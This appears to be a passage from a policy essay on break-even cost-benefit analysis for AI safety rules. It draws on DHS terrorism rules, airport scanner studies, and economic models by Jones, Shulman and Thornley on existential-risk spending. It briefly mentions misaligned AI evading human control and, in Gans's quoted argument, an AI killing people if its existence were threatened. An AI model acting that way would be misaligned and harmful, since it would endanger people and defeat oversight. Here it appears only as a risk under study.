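A law with stronger federal duties would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override a veto. Even if Congress enacted one in 2027, a final analysis before 2028 seems unlikely, because the agency would first have to draft a rule, send it to OIRA and take public comments.

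The White House could act sooner without Congress. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to consider particular measures. LawAI proposes that OIRA build on this practice by regularly reviewing catastrophic risks and looking for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. Phillips-Robins proposes an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates of probability and scale. Either reform could give the government estimates of AI risk before any agency proposes a rule.

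### Does Phillips-Robins's remark still hold?

Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no one had tried to value the control of misaligned AI in a public regulatory analysis, and this still appears to be true. The Commerce Department probably came closest in its 2024 proposal, where it named the evasion of human control as a danger but estimated only the hours of paperwork.

But the reason for the gap has changed. Phillips-Robins attributed it to neglect, since people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have not experienced, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing distant disasters. Since then, the EU and California have adopted laws that cover loss of control over AI. Neither estimated the value of the benefit, because neither had to. The agency that writes the first full federal analysis of such a rule will have no official estimate to copy, and may have to start from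 the cost and calculate how much risk reduction would justify it.

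## Calculating the smallest risk reduction that would justify a rule

Break-even analysis calculates how much a rule must reduce the risk of catastrophe for its expected benefit to equal its cost. The analyst finds this break-even value by dividing the rule's cost by the loss that the catastrophe would cause, without estimating how much the rule actually reduces the risk. The rule is worth its cost if it reduces the risk by more than the break-even value.

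OMB recommends the method when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit. *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill 2021), a paper for the US health department, advises that the method works best when only one value is missing. For the hypothetical AI testing rule, the missing value is the risk reduction.

### The calculation, step by step

The analyst starts with the cost, which for the testing rule is $10 billion over ten years, and subtracts any other benefits with a known dollar value, because the reduction in catastrophic risk only has to justify the rest. If better security also saved developers $2 billion by preventing ordinary thefts of trade secrets, $8 billion would remain. The testing rule example assumes no such savings.

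The next step is to choose several death tolls and put a dollar value on each. At $10 million per statistical life, 10,000 deaths are a loss of $100 billion, and one million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion. The death of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion.

The analyst then divides the cost by the loss. For one million deaths, $10 billion divided by $10 trillion is 0.001, so the rule has to lower the probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.9% over the ten years. The break-even value is about 3 in a million if the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, and 1 in 10 if it would kill ten thousand people. The analyst can check these figures by dividing 1,000 by the death toll, because at $10 million per death the rule has to prevent 1,000 expected deaths to be worth $10 billion.

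The calculation so far treats the catastrophe as happening today. If it would happen in ten years, the analyst divides the loss by 1.34 at a 3% discount rate, or by 1.97 at 7%, and the break-even value rises by the same factor. The table gives the results for the $10 billion rule and for a $100 billion rule.

| Cost of the rule | Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even risk reduction, no discounting | Harm in ten years, 3% rate | Harm in ten years, 7% rate |
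|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 330 million | 0.0003 points | 0.0004 points | 0.0006 points |
| $10 billion | 1 million | 0.1 points | 0.13 points | 0.2 points |
| $10 billion | 10,000 | 10 points | 13 points | 20 points |
| $100 billion | 330 million | 0.003 points | 0.004 points | 0.006 points |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 1 point | 1.3 points | 2 points |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 100 points | Impossible | Impossible |

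All the results are in percentage points. Two of them are impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 100 points. For a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, the $100 billion rule could break even only if the disaster were certain to happen immediately without the rule and impossible with it.

Changing the discount rate at most doubles the break-even value here, while changing the death toll alters it by a factor of 33,000. The last two columns overstate the effect of discounting because they count all the harm at the end of the period. If the catastrophe were equally likely in each of the ten years, the 0.2 points in the second row would be about 0.14.

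Finally, someone has to judge whether the rule could plausibly reduce the risk by that much. Baxter and colleagues describe a study of new protective clothing for firefighters who fight wildfires. The clothing would pay for itself if it reduced deaths and injuries by about 3.42%. The researchers considered that reduction to be at the very low end of what was plausible, so they thought the clothing was very likely to be worthwhile. Researchers can test clothing in a fire, and they know roughly how many firefighters die. An agency deciding whether testing AI systems would lower the chance of a million deaths by 0.1 percentage points has much less evidence.

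### How the Department of Homeland Security has used the method

Terrorism poses a similar problem, since large attacks are rare and nobody can observe the ones that a rule prevents. In 2008 Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued a rule requiring most people entering the United States by land or sea from within the Western Hemisphere to show a passport or another approved document. CBP (2008) put the cost at $314 million a year, at a 7% discount rate, but did not estimate how much the rule would lower the chance of an attack. CBP said that there had been few recent attacks in the country and that the records did not show whether a passport requirement would have stopped them. Projecting past attacks forward would also have meant predicting terrorists' motives and opportunities.

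CBP instead calculated what share of all losses from terrorism the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by LaTourrette and Willis (2007) of the RAND Corporation, introduced the method. It divides the yearly cost of the rule by the expected yearly loss from terrorism, which came from a model that the firm Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The firm got its attack probabilities by questioning experts twice a year. CBP found that the rule had to prevent between 5.5% and 14% of losses at the standard level of threat, and between 2.8% and 27% when CBP also varied the threat.

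CBP therefore avoided estimating the risk reduction, but it still needed a baseline risk, which it took from the insurers' model. The break-even reduction depended heavily on that baseline. LaTourrette and Willis calculated that a version of the rule costing $360 million a year would have to remove about 6% of the risk if expected losses were $6 billion a year, but about 70% if they were $0.5 billion. An AI agency can do without a baseline by stating its break-even value in percentage points, as in the table above.

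The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of the department, used a version that needs no baseline. It began installing body scanners at airports in 2008, and a court later ordered it to take public comments on their use. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, complained that TSA's 2013 proposal did not estimate how much scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack and did not "even conduct a break-even analysis". TSA added one to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). The scanners cost about $205 million a year, so to break even they had to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on aircraft size. These figures imply a loss of about $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack, counting only direct losses and not wider damage to the economy.

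### Criticisms and defenses of that practice

The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller had already published their own break-even analysis of the scanners, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (2011). They assumed that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year, that an attack would cause a loss of $2 billion to $50 billion, and that scanners would remove only 5% to 10% of the risk. Other checks might catch a bomber anyway, they argued, and a small bomb often fails to explode or to bring down the plane. With average figures, the scanners were worth their cost only if more than one attack every two years would otherwise succeed on flights from US airports. To be 90% sure that the scanners were worth it, one would have to expect 1.6 to 3.3 such attacks a year.

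This result measures something different from TSA's, although it looks much worse for the scanners. TSA calculated how many attacks the scanners had to prevent, while Stewart and Mueller calculated how many would have to succeed without them. Scanners that remove 10% of the risk can prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years only if an attack would otherwise succeed every six months to 2.4 years. Between September 2001 and the first scanners in 2008, nobody blew up an airliner that had left a US airport.

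Stewart and Mueller's result was also too pessimistic in one respect, because they assumed TSA would buy 1,800 scanners and it deployed about 800. At a cost of $205 million a year, with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, the scanners break even at about one attack every ten years. That rate is easier to believe, though still a matter of opinion.

Mueller and Stewart have made the same criticism of homeland security spending in general. In an abstract quoted in Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, they accuse officials of neglecting probability by concentrating on worst cases. According to Knowledge Problem's *Homeland security eroding your human rights without any benefit cost analysis*, they calculated that the increase in such spending after 2001 would be worthwhile only if it deterred four attacks a day. That number would be lower if the attacks were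 more destructive. In their comments to TSA on the scanner proposal, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) wrote that independent studies had found the scanners fell far short of justifying their cost, even assuming they worked.

Others defend the method as the best available. The Mercatus Center, reviewing the analysis of a different rule, on security for large private aircraft, called break-even analysis "about as good as it can do" because the benefits of averting terrorism were probably unmeasurable. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenges to the scanner rule and thought none of them strong enough to merit a published opinion. But the challengers objected mainly to the invasion of privacy, so the case is weak evidence of what judges think of break-even analysis.

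The department still issues large rules without a figure for their benefits. A 2025 Coast Guard rule on cybersecurity in shipping costs about $139 million a year, and GAO noted that the Coast Guard said it could not quantify or monetize the benefits.

### How the method goes wrong

An analyst can make almost any rule pass by assuming a large enough loss. If the catastrophe would kill every American, a $1 trillion rule breaks even at a risk reduction of 0.03 percentage points, and a $1 million leaflet about AI safety breaks even at 3 in 10 billion. Nobody could show that the leaflet achieves less than that. The agency should therefore also report results for smaller disasters and explain how the rule would prevent each one. It can also repeat the calculation for a measure that everyone considers useless. If that measure passes too, the low break-even value is not an argument for the rule.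 Baxter and colleagues warn that an extremely unlikely worst case can distract decision-makers. Whether governments should act on tiny probabilities of vast losses is a separate dispute.

Another mistake is to compare the break-even value with the baseline probability instead of with the reduction the rule would achieve. Suppose an agency calculates a break-even value of 0.1 percentage points, cites experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and concludes that the rule passes by a factor of ten. The rule passes only if it removes at least a tenth of that 1%. This error also favors the rule. The agency can avoid it by showing what share of the baseline the rule has to remove. The next table does this for the $10 billion rule, without discounting.

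| Baseline probability over ten years | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 330 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All of the risk | 1/100 | 1/33,000 |
| 1% | Impossible | 1/10 | 1/3,300 |
| 0.1% | Impossible | All of the risk | 1/330 |
| 0.01% | Impossible | Impossible | 1/33 |

The baseline has to refer to the same event as the death toll. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance of some kind of AI catastrophe may think one that kills everybody is far less likely, so the agency should not combine that 10% with the last column. Mueller and Stewart criticize security officials for the related mistake of citing relative instead of absolute risk.

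The choice of scenario can raise or lower the result. LaTourrette and Willis estimated that the border rule, at $425 million a year, would pay for itself if it prevented one nuclear explosion every 100 years, assuming an average loss of $42 billion. With the largest loss in the insurers' model, $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. A supporter of the AI rule could likewise present only the scenario with 330 million deaths, and an opponent only the one with 10,000. The agency should choose its scenarios before calculating, and publish all the results.

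Looking at scenarios one at a time can also make a rule seem worse than it is. Suppose the testing rule lowers the chance of a disaster with one million deaths by 0.05 percentage points, and the chance of a separate disaster with 10,000 deaths by 5 points. Neither reduction reaches the break-even value for its scenario, but each is worth $5 billion, so together they cover the rule's cost. LaTourrette and Willis therefore prefer to combine scenarios when a measure works against many kinds of attack, and to use a single scenario when it is aimed at one.

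A rule that breaks even is not necessarily the best one available. CBP considered three alternatives that would have cost roughly two to two and a half times as much as its border rule. It rejected them as too burdensome for low-risk travelers and, in one case, because of long waits at the border. But it compared only costs and did not estimate how much more terrorism each alternative would prevent.

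Suppose the AI agency could require testing alone for $4 billion, or testing and security for $10 billion. In a disaster with one million deaths, testing alone might reduce the risk by 0.08 percentage points, for a net benefit of $4 billion. The full rule might reduce it by 0.11 points, for a net benefit of $1 billion. Both options pass a cost-benefit test, but testing alone has the larger net benefit. An agency that analyzes only its preferred version, whether that is the cheaper or the more expensive one, will tend to overlook a better alternative. A separate break-even calculation for the extra cost can prevent this. In this example, adding security would have to reduce the risk by a further 0.06 points to justify the additional $6 billion, but it reduces the risk by only 0.03.

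Break-even analyses can also omit harm that the rule itself causes. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that aviation security measures cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some people avoid the checks by driving, which is more dangerous than flying. If the scanners caused a tenth of those deaths, then at Stewart and Mueller's value of $6.5 million per life, the loss would be about $325 million a year, which is more than the scanners cost. A security measure can also shift an attack to another target instead of preventing it.

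Such omissions favor the rule. An AI agency should add ordinary harms, including the loss of useful AI, to the cost before dividing. It should also subtract any catastrophic risk that the rule creates. If testing removes 0.15 percentage points of risk from the leading developers but adds 0.08 points by driving work to careless developers, the net reduction is 0.07 points, which is too small to justify the rule if the catastrophe would kill one million people.

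Leaving out part of the loss, by contrast, makes the break-even value too high. The insurers' model behind the border rule excluded government buildings, victims who were not at work, and indirect economic damage. CBP acknowledged that the rule therefore needed a smaller risk reduction than its figures implied. The AI example also leaves out part of the loss, and an agency that did the same should say so.

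### The judgment that remains

LaTourrette and Willis point out that break-even analysis shows what a regulation needs to achieve, but that a regulator still has to estimate what it will achieve. How hard this is depends on the break-even value. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The $10 billion rule breaks even if it lowers that chance by 0.01 percentage points, which is a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the risk, respectively. If all three think that testing and security would remove at least a tenth of the risk, they can agree that the rule is worth its cost even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

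If the same probabilities apply to a catastrophe with one million deaths, the estimates no longer lead to the same conclusion. The rule would have to remove the entire risk on the lowest estimate, which nobody would expect it to do, but only a hundredth of the risk on the highest. The agency then has to say which estimates it finds credible and why.

It can make that judgment easier to check by dividing it into parts. Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 1%, and tests would detect the danger in half of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe. Developers would fix half of the dangers detected, and half of those fixes would not have happened without the rule. The rule would then remove an eighth of the risk, or 0.125 percentage points, which is more than the 0.1 points needed to justify it if a catastrophe would kill one million people. Critics can dispute each fraction separately,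 but each is still an estimated probability.

Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, supports break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), but thinks it is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing value. A well-supported claim that the AI rule would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points would be enough to justify it, and the agency would not need a point probability. The agency has to find evidence for that claim outside the break-even calculation, and an official has to be willing to defend that evidence.

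## Judging whether a case for AI safety spending needs a probability or only a minimum

The dispute over how likely an AI catastrophe is may matter less than it seems if a well-supported minimum can replace a point probability. Two economic cases for spending far more on safety appear to rely on a minimum. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a 1% risk of human extinction, which he considers fairly conservative. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume that a package of measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which they call a low bar. Both cases depend on how much the spending would reduce risk, but neither paper offers much evidence of the size of that reduction.

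### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of a single event that would kill everyone. The event would happen, if at all, at the end of a period of about ten years. The more people spend, the smaller the risk. They should keep spending until the next dollar would buy a risk reduction worth less than the consumption it costs. At that point:

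s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. If the remaining years are worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, the ratio is about 180.

Jones's first estimate uses numbers that he thinks are probably low: 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. An effectiveness of 0.01 is a modest assumption, since it means that spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP), but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

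In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with a risk ten times lower and an effectiveness ten times higher (0.1 × 0.1% × 180). A critic who accepts a risk of at least 1% can therefore reject the 1.8% by assuming a lower effectiveness.

The short equation is incomplete because both effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. The full model specifies how:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

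In this formula, δ is the baseline probability, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how quickly the spending works. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. The table gives his assumptions.

| Assumption | Baseline value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
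| Risk of extinction without spending (δ) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removed by spending one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

On the baseline values, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones pointed out in slides from August 2025. The model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the baseline risk is halved, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. These results give no weight to future generations, and including one as large as the present generation raises the baseline result to 29.5%.

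Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so 65.1% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

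The published chapter's abstract makes the same main claims, although Jones now places the risk in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. He still cited the 8% average and the one-third of runs with no spending when Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

### The minimum risk in Jones's model

The model gives zero whenever even the first dollar of spending would cost more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Society should spend nothing if

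ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of income. A person of 40 will have fewer years left when the risk arrives, so Jones lowers the value of their remaining life from 180 years of consumption to about 120, which includes a small discount. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, willingness to pay is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold.

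The product is proportional to the baseline probability, so it reaches 1 when that probability is about 0.33%. This is the minimum risk that justifies any spending in the model. The test simplifies a logarithm, and without that simplification the minimum is about 0.24%. The US death rate from Covid-19, which Jones uses as a benchmark for AI risk, was about 0.3%, between the two minimums.

The minimum rises quickly if mitigation works less well. The table shows this for a ten-year period and Jones's baseline value of life. Its last column corrects a problem explained below.

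| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | Share of that removed by a year's GDP | Minimum risk, Jones's approximation | Minimum risk, exact formula | Exact formula, counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.33% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.83% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.83% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 8% | 78% |
| 50% | 1% | 17% | 16% | Impossible |

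The model's minimums are probably too low, because it appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of a $56,000 annual income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's own rule of thumb values removing an entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, or 5% to 10% of income a year over one or two decades. By that measure too, paying 15.8% a year to remove a third of that risk is too much.

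Counting all ten years of cost removes T from the test, and the product for a 1% risk falls from 3 to 0.3. The best level of spending is then zero in the baseline case and, by a rough recalculation, in most of the simulations too. With a 5% baseline risk, the best level in the corrected model is still 8.3% of GDP a year. But this argument needs a much stronger assumption, which many people who would grant a 1% risk of extinction would dispute.

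A smaller budget is easier to defend. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls spending a third of 1% of US GDP on safety, or $100 billion a year, "easy to justify". Over ten years that would be $1 trillion. To break even, it would have to lower the chance of an event that kills all 330 million Americans by 0.03 percentage points, about a thirtieth of a 1% risk. Someone who accepts the 1% might well find that plausible, but Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness imply a reduction of only about 0.011 points.

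On the same assumptions, the hypothetical $10 billion testing rule would also fail to break even, because it would lower a 1% extinction risk by about 1 in a million and would need to lower it by 3 in a million. This is weak evidence against the rule, because Jones did not derive his effectiveness figures from any measurement. A rule aimed at a few leading developers could achieve far more per dollar than he assumes, or it could achieve nothing. Jones ended his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is that mitigation spending works.

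### Shulman and Thornley's case

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley give a minimum for the risk reduction itself. They propose a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.

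Their calculation then runs as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting for ten years at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

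The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. Several of these choices understate the package's net benefit. Shulman and Thornley count the whole cost at the start of the decade and the benefit only at the end. They also leave out foreign lives and smaller disasters. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that they consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

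The package costs $400 billion and yields $646 billion in benefits at the assumed reduction of 0.1 points, so it breaks even at a reduction of about 0.062 points. Counting only the years of life that Americans alive today would gain lowers the benefit to $517 billion and raises the break-even reduction to about 0.077 points. The assumed reduction exceeds both values, but not by a large margin.

This calculation doesn't use a baseline probability. Shulman and Thornley do estimate one, mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. These give a combined risk of about 17% for the century and 1.85% for the decade. They add that the figures need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risks to "exceed some low value".

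A low baseline risk is enough to justify the package only for someone who expects the measures to be very effective. If the risk this decade is 1.85%, the package has to remove about a thirtieth of it to pass the cost-benefit test. If the risk is 0.1%, the package has to remove 62% of it, which is much harder to believe. Below 0.062%, the package cannot pass even if it removes all of the risk.

To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in the respects we are unsure about, with each possibility as common as the evidence suggests. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. This helps readers picture what the figure means, but it restates the claim. They acknowledge that a full defense would need more detail than the chapter has room for.

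AI safety and governance also make up a very small part of the package, at up to $10 billion of the about $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize. Nearly all the rest is for defenses against pandemics, which have a separate justification that doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

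There is no comparable record for AI, so an agency should test the AI spending separately. In a combined calculation, AI spending that achieved nothing could pass because of the benefits of the pandemic measures. To pass on its own, $10 billion of AI spending would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This is a far easier test than the one for the whole package, but passing it still requires some reason to think that the money would have an effect.

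### When a floor is enough

For a single measure with a fixed cost, the minimum baseline probability is the break-even risk reduction divided by the share of the risk that the measure removes. A measure that removes less of the risk needs a higher baseline. If it might remove none, no baseline is high enough to guarantee that the measure is worth its cost.

An agency can get around this last problem by averaging. If it thinks testing is equally likely to remove a fifth of the risk or none of it, the average is a tenth. But "equally likely" is itself a point probability, so the dispute shifts from the probability of catastrophe to the probability that the rule works. That may be a better number to argue about, since officials can observe whether tests find dangers and whether developers fix them, but not how often AI causes extinction.

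The minimum probabilities behind the baseline also depend partly on point estimates. Jones supports his 1% by citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In the August 2025 slides, he used the 5% median to argue that AI is at least as dangerous as Covid-19. Shulman and Thornley cite an earlier survey with a median of 5%, alongside Ord's 10%. Lowering the figure from 5% to 1% makes the assumption more cautious, but a reader who thinks the surveys are uninformative has no reason to accept 1% either. The simulations also have a central estimate, because a uniform distribution from 0% to 2% has a mean of 1%.

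A minimum probability is also little help in deciding how much to spend. Jones told Gilson that he could not give the exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, one estimate put global spending on existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million a year. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or 3,000 times as much. A minimum could show that $100 million is too little, but the choice between $1 billion and $300 billion depends on what each additional dollar would achieve. An agency has the same difficulty when it decides how strict to make its testing rule, but not when it decides only whether to adopt a single fixed version.

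Some choices hardly depend on the probability of catastrophe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research and must decide which of the other two uses should give up computing power. The point at which the answer changes is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 75%. The size of the benefit does depend on that chance. Taking the computing power from customers, and using more of it early, cuts a 25% chance to 14% and a 75% chance to 51%.

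Gan's regulator has already decided how much service customers may lose, so the result helps a government design a policy it has decided to pay for. An agency deciding whether $10 billion is too much still has to compare that cost with the reduction in risk.

### Objections from other economists

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat, but doubts that people value preventing extinction at the summed value of the individual lives. She tests this against US spending on asteroid defense, estimating that about $3 billion lowered the chance of losing the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person ten years from now.

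If that lower figure were right, every minimum in Jones's model would rise tenfold. The break-even value for Shulman and Thornley's package would rise from 0.062 to about 0.58 percentage points, more than their preferred estimate of what the package would achieve. But Chevalier also suggests that spending may be low because the public has trouble judging very small probabilities. If so, the low spending is a mistake that agencies should not copy. Her figure also depends on a guess that the money halved the asteroid risk.

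Chevalier also expects countries to leave the spending to others, since everyone benefits when one country prevents extinction. Shulman and Thornley can reply that their package passes a cost-benefit test even when only American lives are counted, and that sharing the cost would improve the result. This addresses who pays, but not her further point that other countries might respond to US limits on AI by taking more risks themselves, which would shrink the risk reduction that both cases depend on.

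In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the effectiveness value of 0.01 and listed biases that could distort the expert survey, including overconfidence and question wording. He also asked whether society should plan for the worst probability in a plausible range. An agency that did so would need an upper bound on the probability instead of a minimum.

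Others question whether superintelligent AI would kill people at all. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that an AI would kill everyone only if people threatened its existence, and that people will not threaten something so valuable to them. Jones's model can reflect this doubt with a lower baseline probability, perhaps one below the minimum. But Jones also considers people using AI to make a deadly virus, and Gans agrees that malicious use deserves more attention.

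Gans's other objection is that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically, which he thinks nobody will do because AI is too valuable. Lashkari also noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development. In Jones's model, people who pay for safety give up only consumption. He takes it as given that society will develop AI, having weighed faster growth against extinction in an earlier paper. Any delay to useful AI would therefore raise the minimum risk reduction needed to justify the spending. If a testing rule cost developers $10 billion and the delay it caused cost society another $90 billion in benefits, it would have to reduce the risk by ten times as much as a rule that cost only the $10 billion.

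## Weighing rules that delay or give up the benefits of AI

A minimum probability of catastrophe can justify a cheap safety rule because the rule costs very little compared with the possible loss. If AI has at least a 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans, the $10 billion testing rule needs to remove only 1/3,300 of that risk to justify its cost. The decision would be much the same if the true chance were 20%.

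The choice is harder for a pause in AI development, a cap on AI capabilities, or a ban, because people would lose the growth and medical treatments that AI would have brought. That loss may be as large as the expected loss from the catastrophe. A pause that costs society $33 trillion has to lower the chance of the same catastrophe by one percentage point to break even. It would have to remove the entire risk if the baseline probability is 1%, but only a twentieth of the risk if the baseline is 20%. An agency that knows only that the risk is at least 1% therefore cannot tell whether to pause.

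### How much risk faster growth is worth

Before writing about safety spending, Jones compared growth with extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year. In the simplest version, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone. It should continue as long as

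annual risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about $250,000, or about 6 times a year's consumption of roughly $40,000. It is therefore worth starting to run the AI only if the annual risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so at some point they should stop running it.

How soon they should stop depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into wellbeing. Its main parameter, γ, measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. At an annual extinction risk of 1%, a society with a γ of 1 would run the AI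 for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. A society with a γ of 2 would stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At an annual risk of 2%, neither society would start.

Jones calls these annual risks "completely made up". A fuller version of the model doesn't use them and instead calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. It assumes that society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme case, immediately becomes infinite.

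The cut-off for a γ of 2 and 10% growth takes three lines to reproduce. Wellbeing is 7 − 1/consumption, with today's consumption set at 1, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts future wellbeing at 2% a year, half of it for the death rate. Over all future years, this gives:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI, if humanity survives: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
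- Cut-off: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

The 350 is the value of living at the ceiling forever, and the amount subtracted is the value lost until growth closes the gap. Even infinite consumption would remove only the 8.3, raising the cut-off to 7.1%.

Lower mortality has a much larger effect. If AI also halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5%, the value with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458, and the cut-off rises to 29%. People near the ceiling gain little from more consumption but a great deal from more years at that level. Longer lives and extinction risk are also measured in the same units, so one can offset the other.

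| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cut-off. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality, because more is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the lower rate raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future people also count for more.

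*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a far lower figure. With a γ of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, it is about 45%. In the paper's baseline case, AI that was certain to end humanity would still be worth developing if it took at least 196 years to do so, because discounting makes such a distant loss small.

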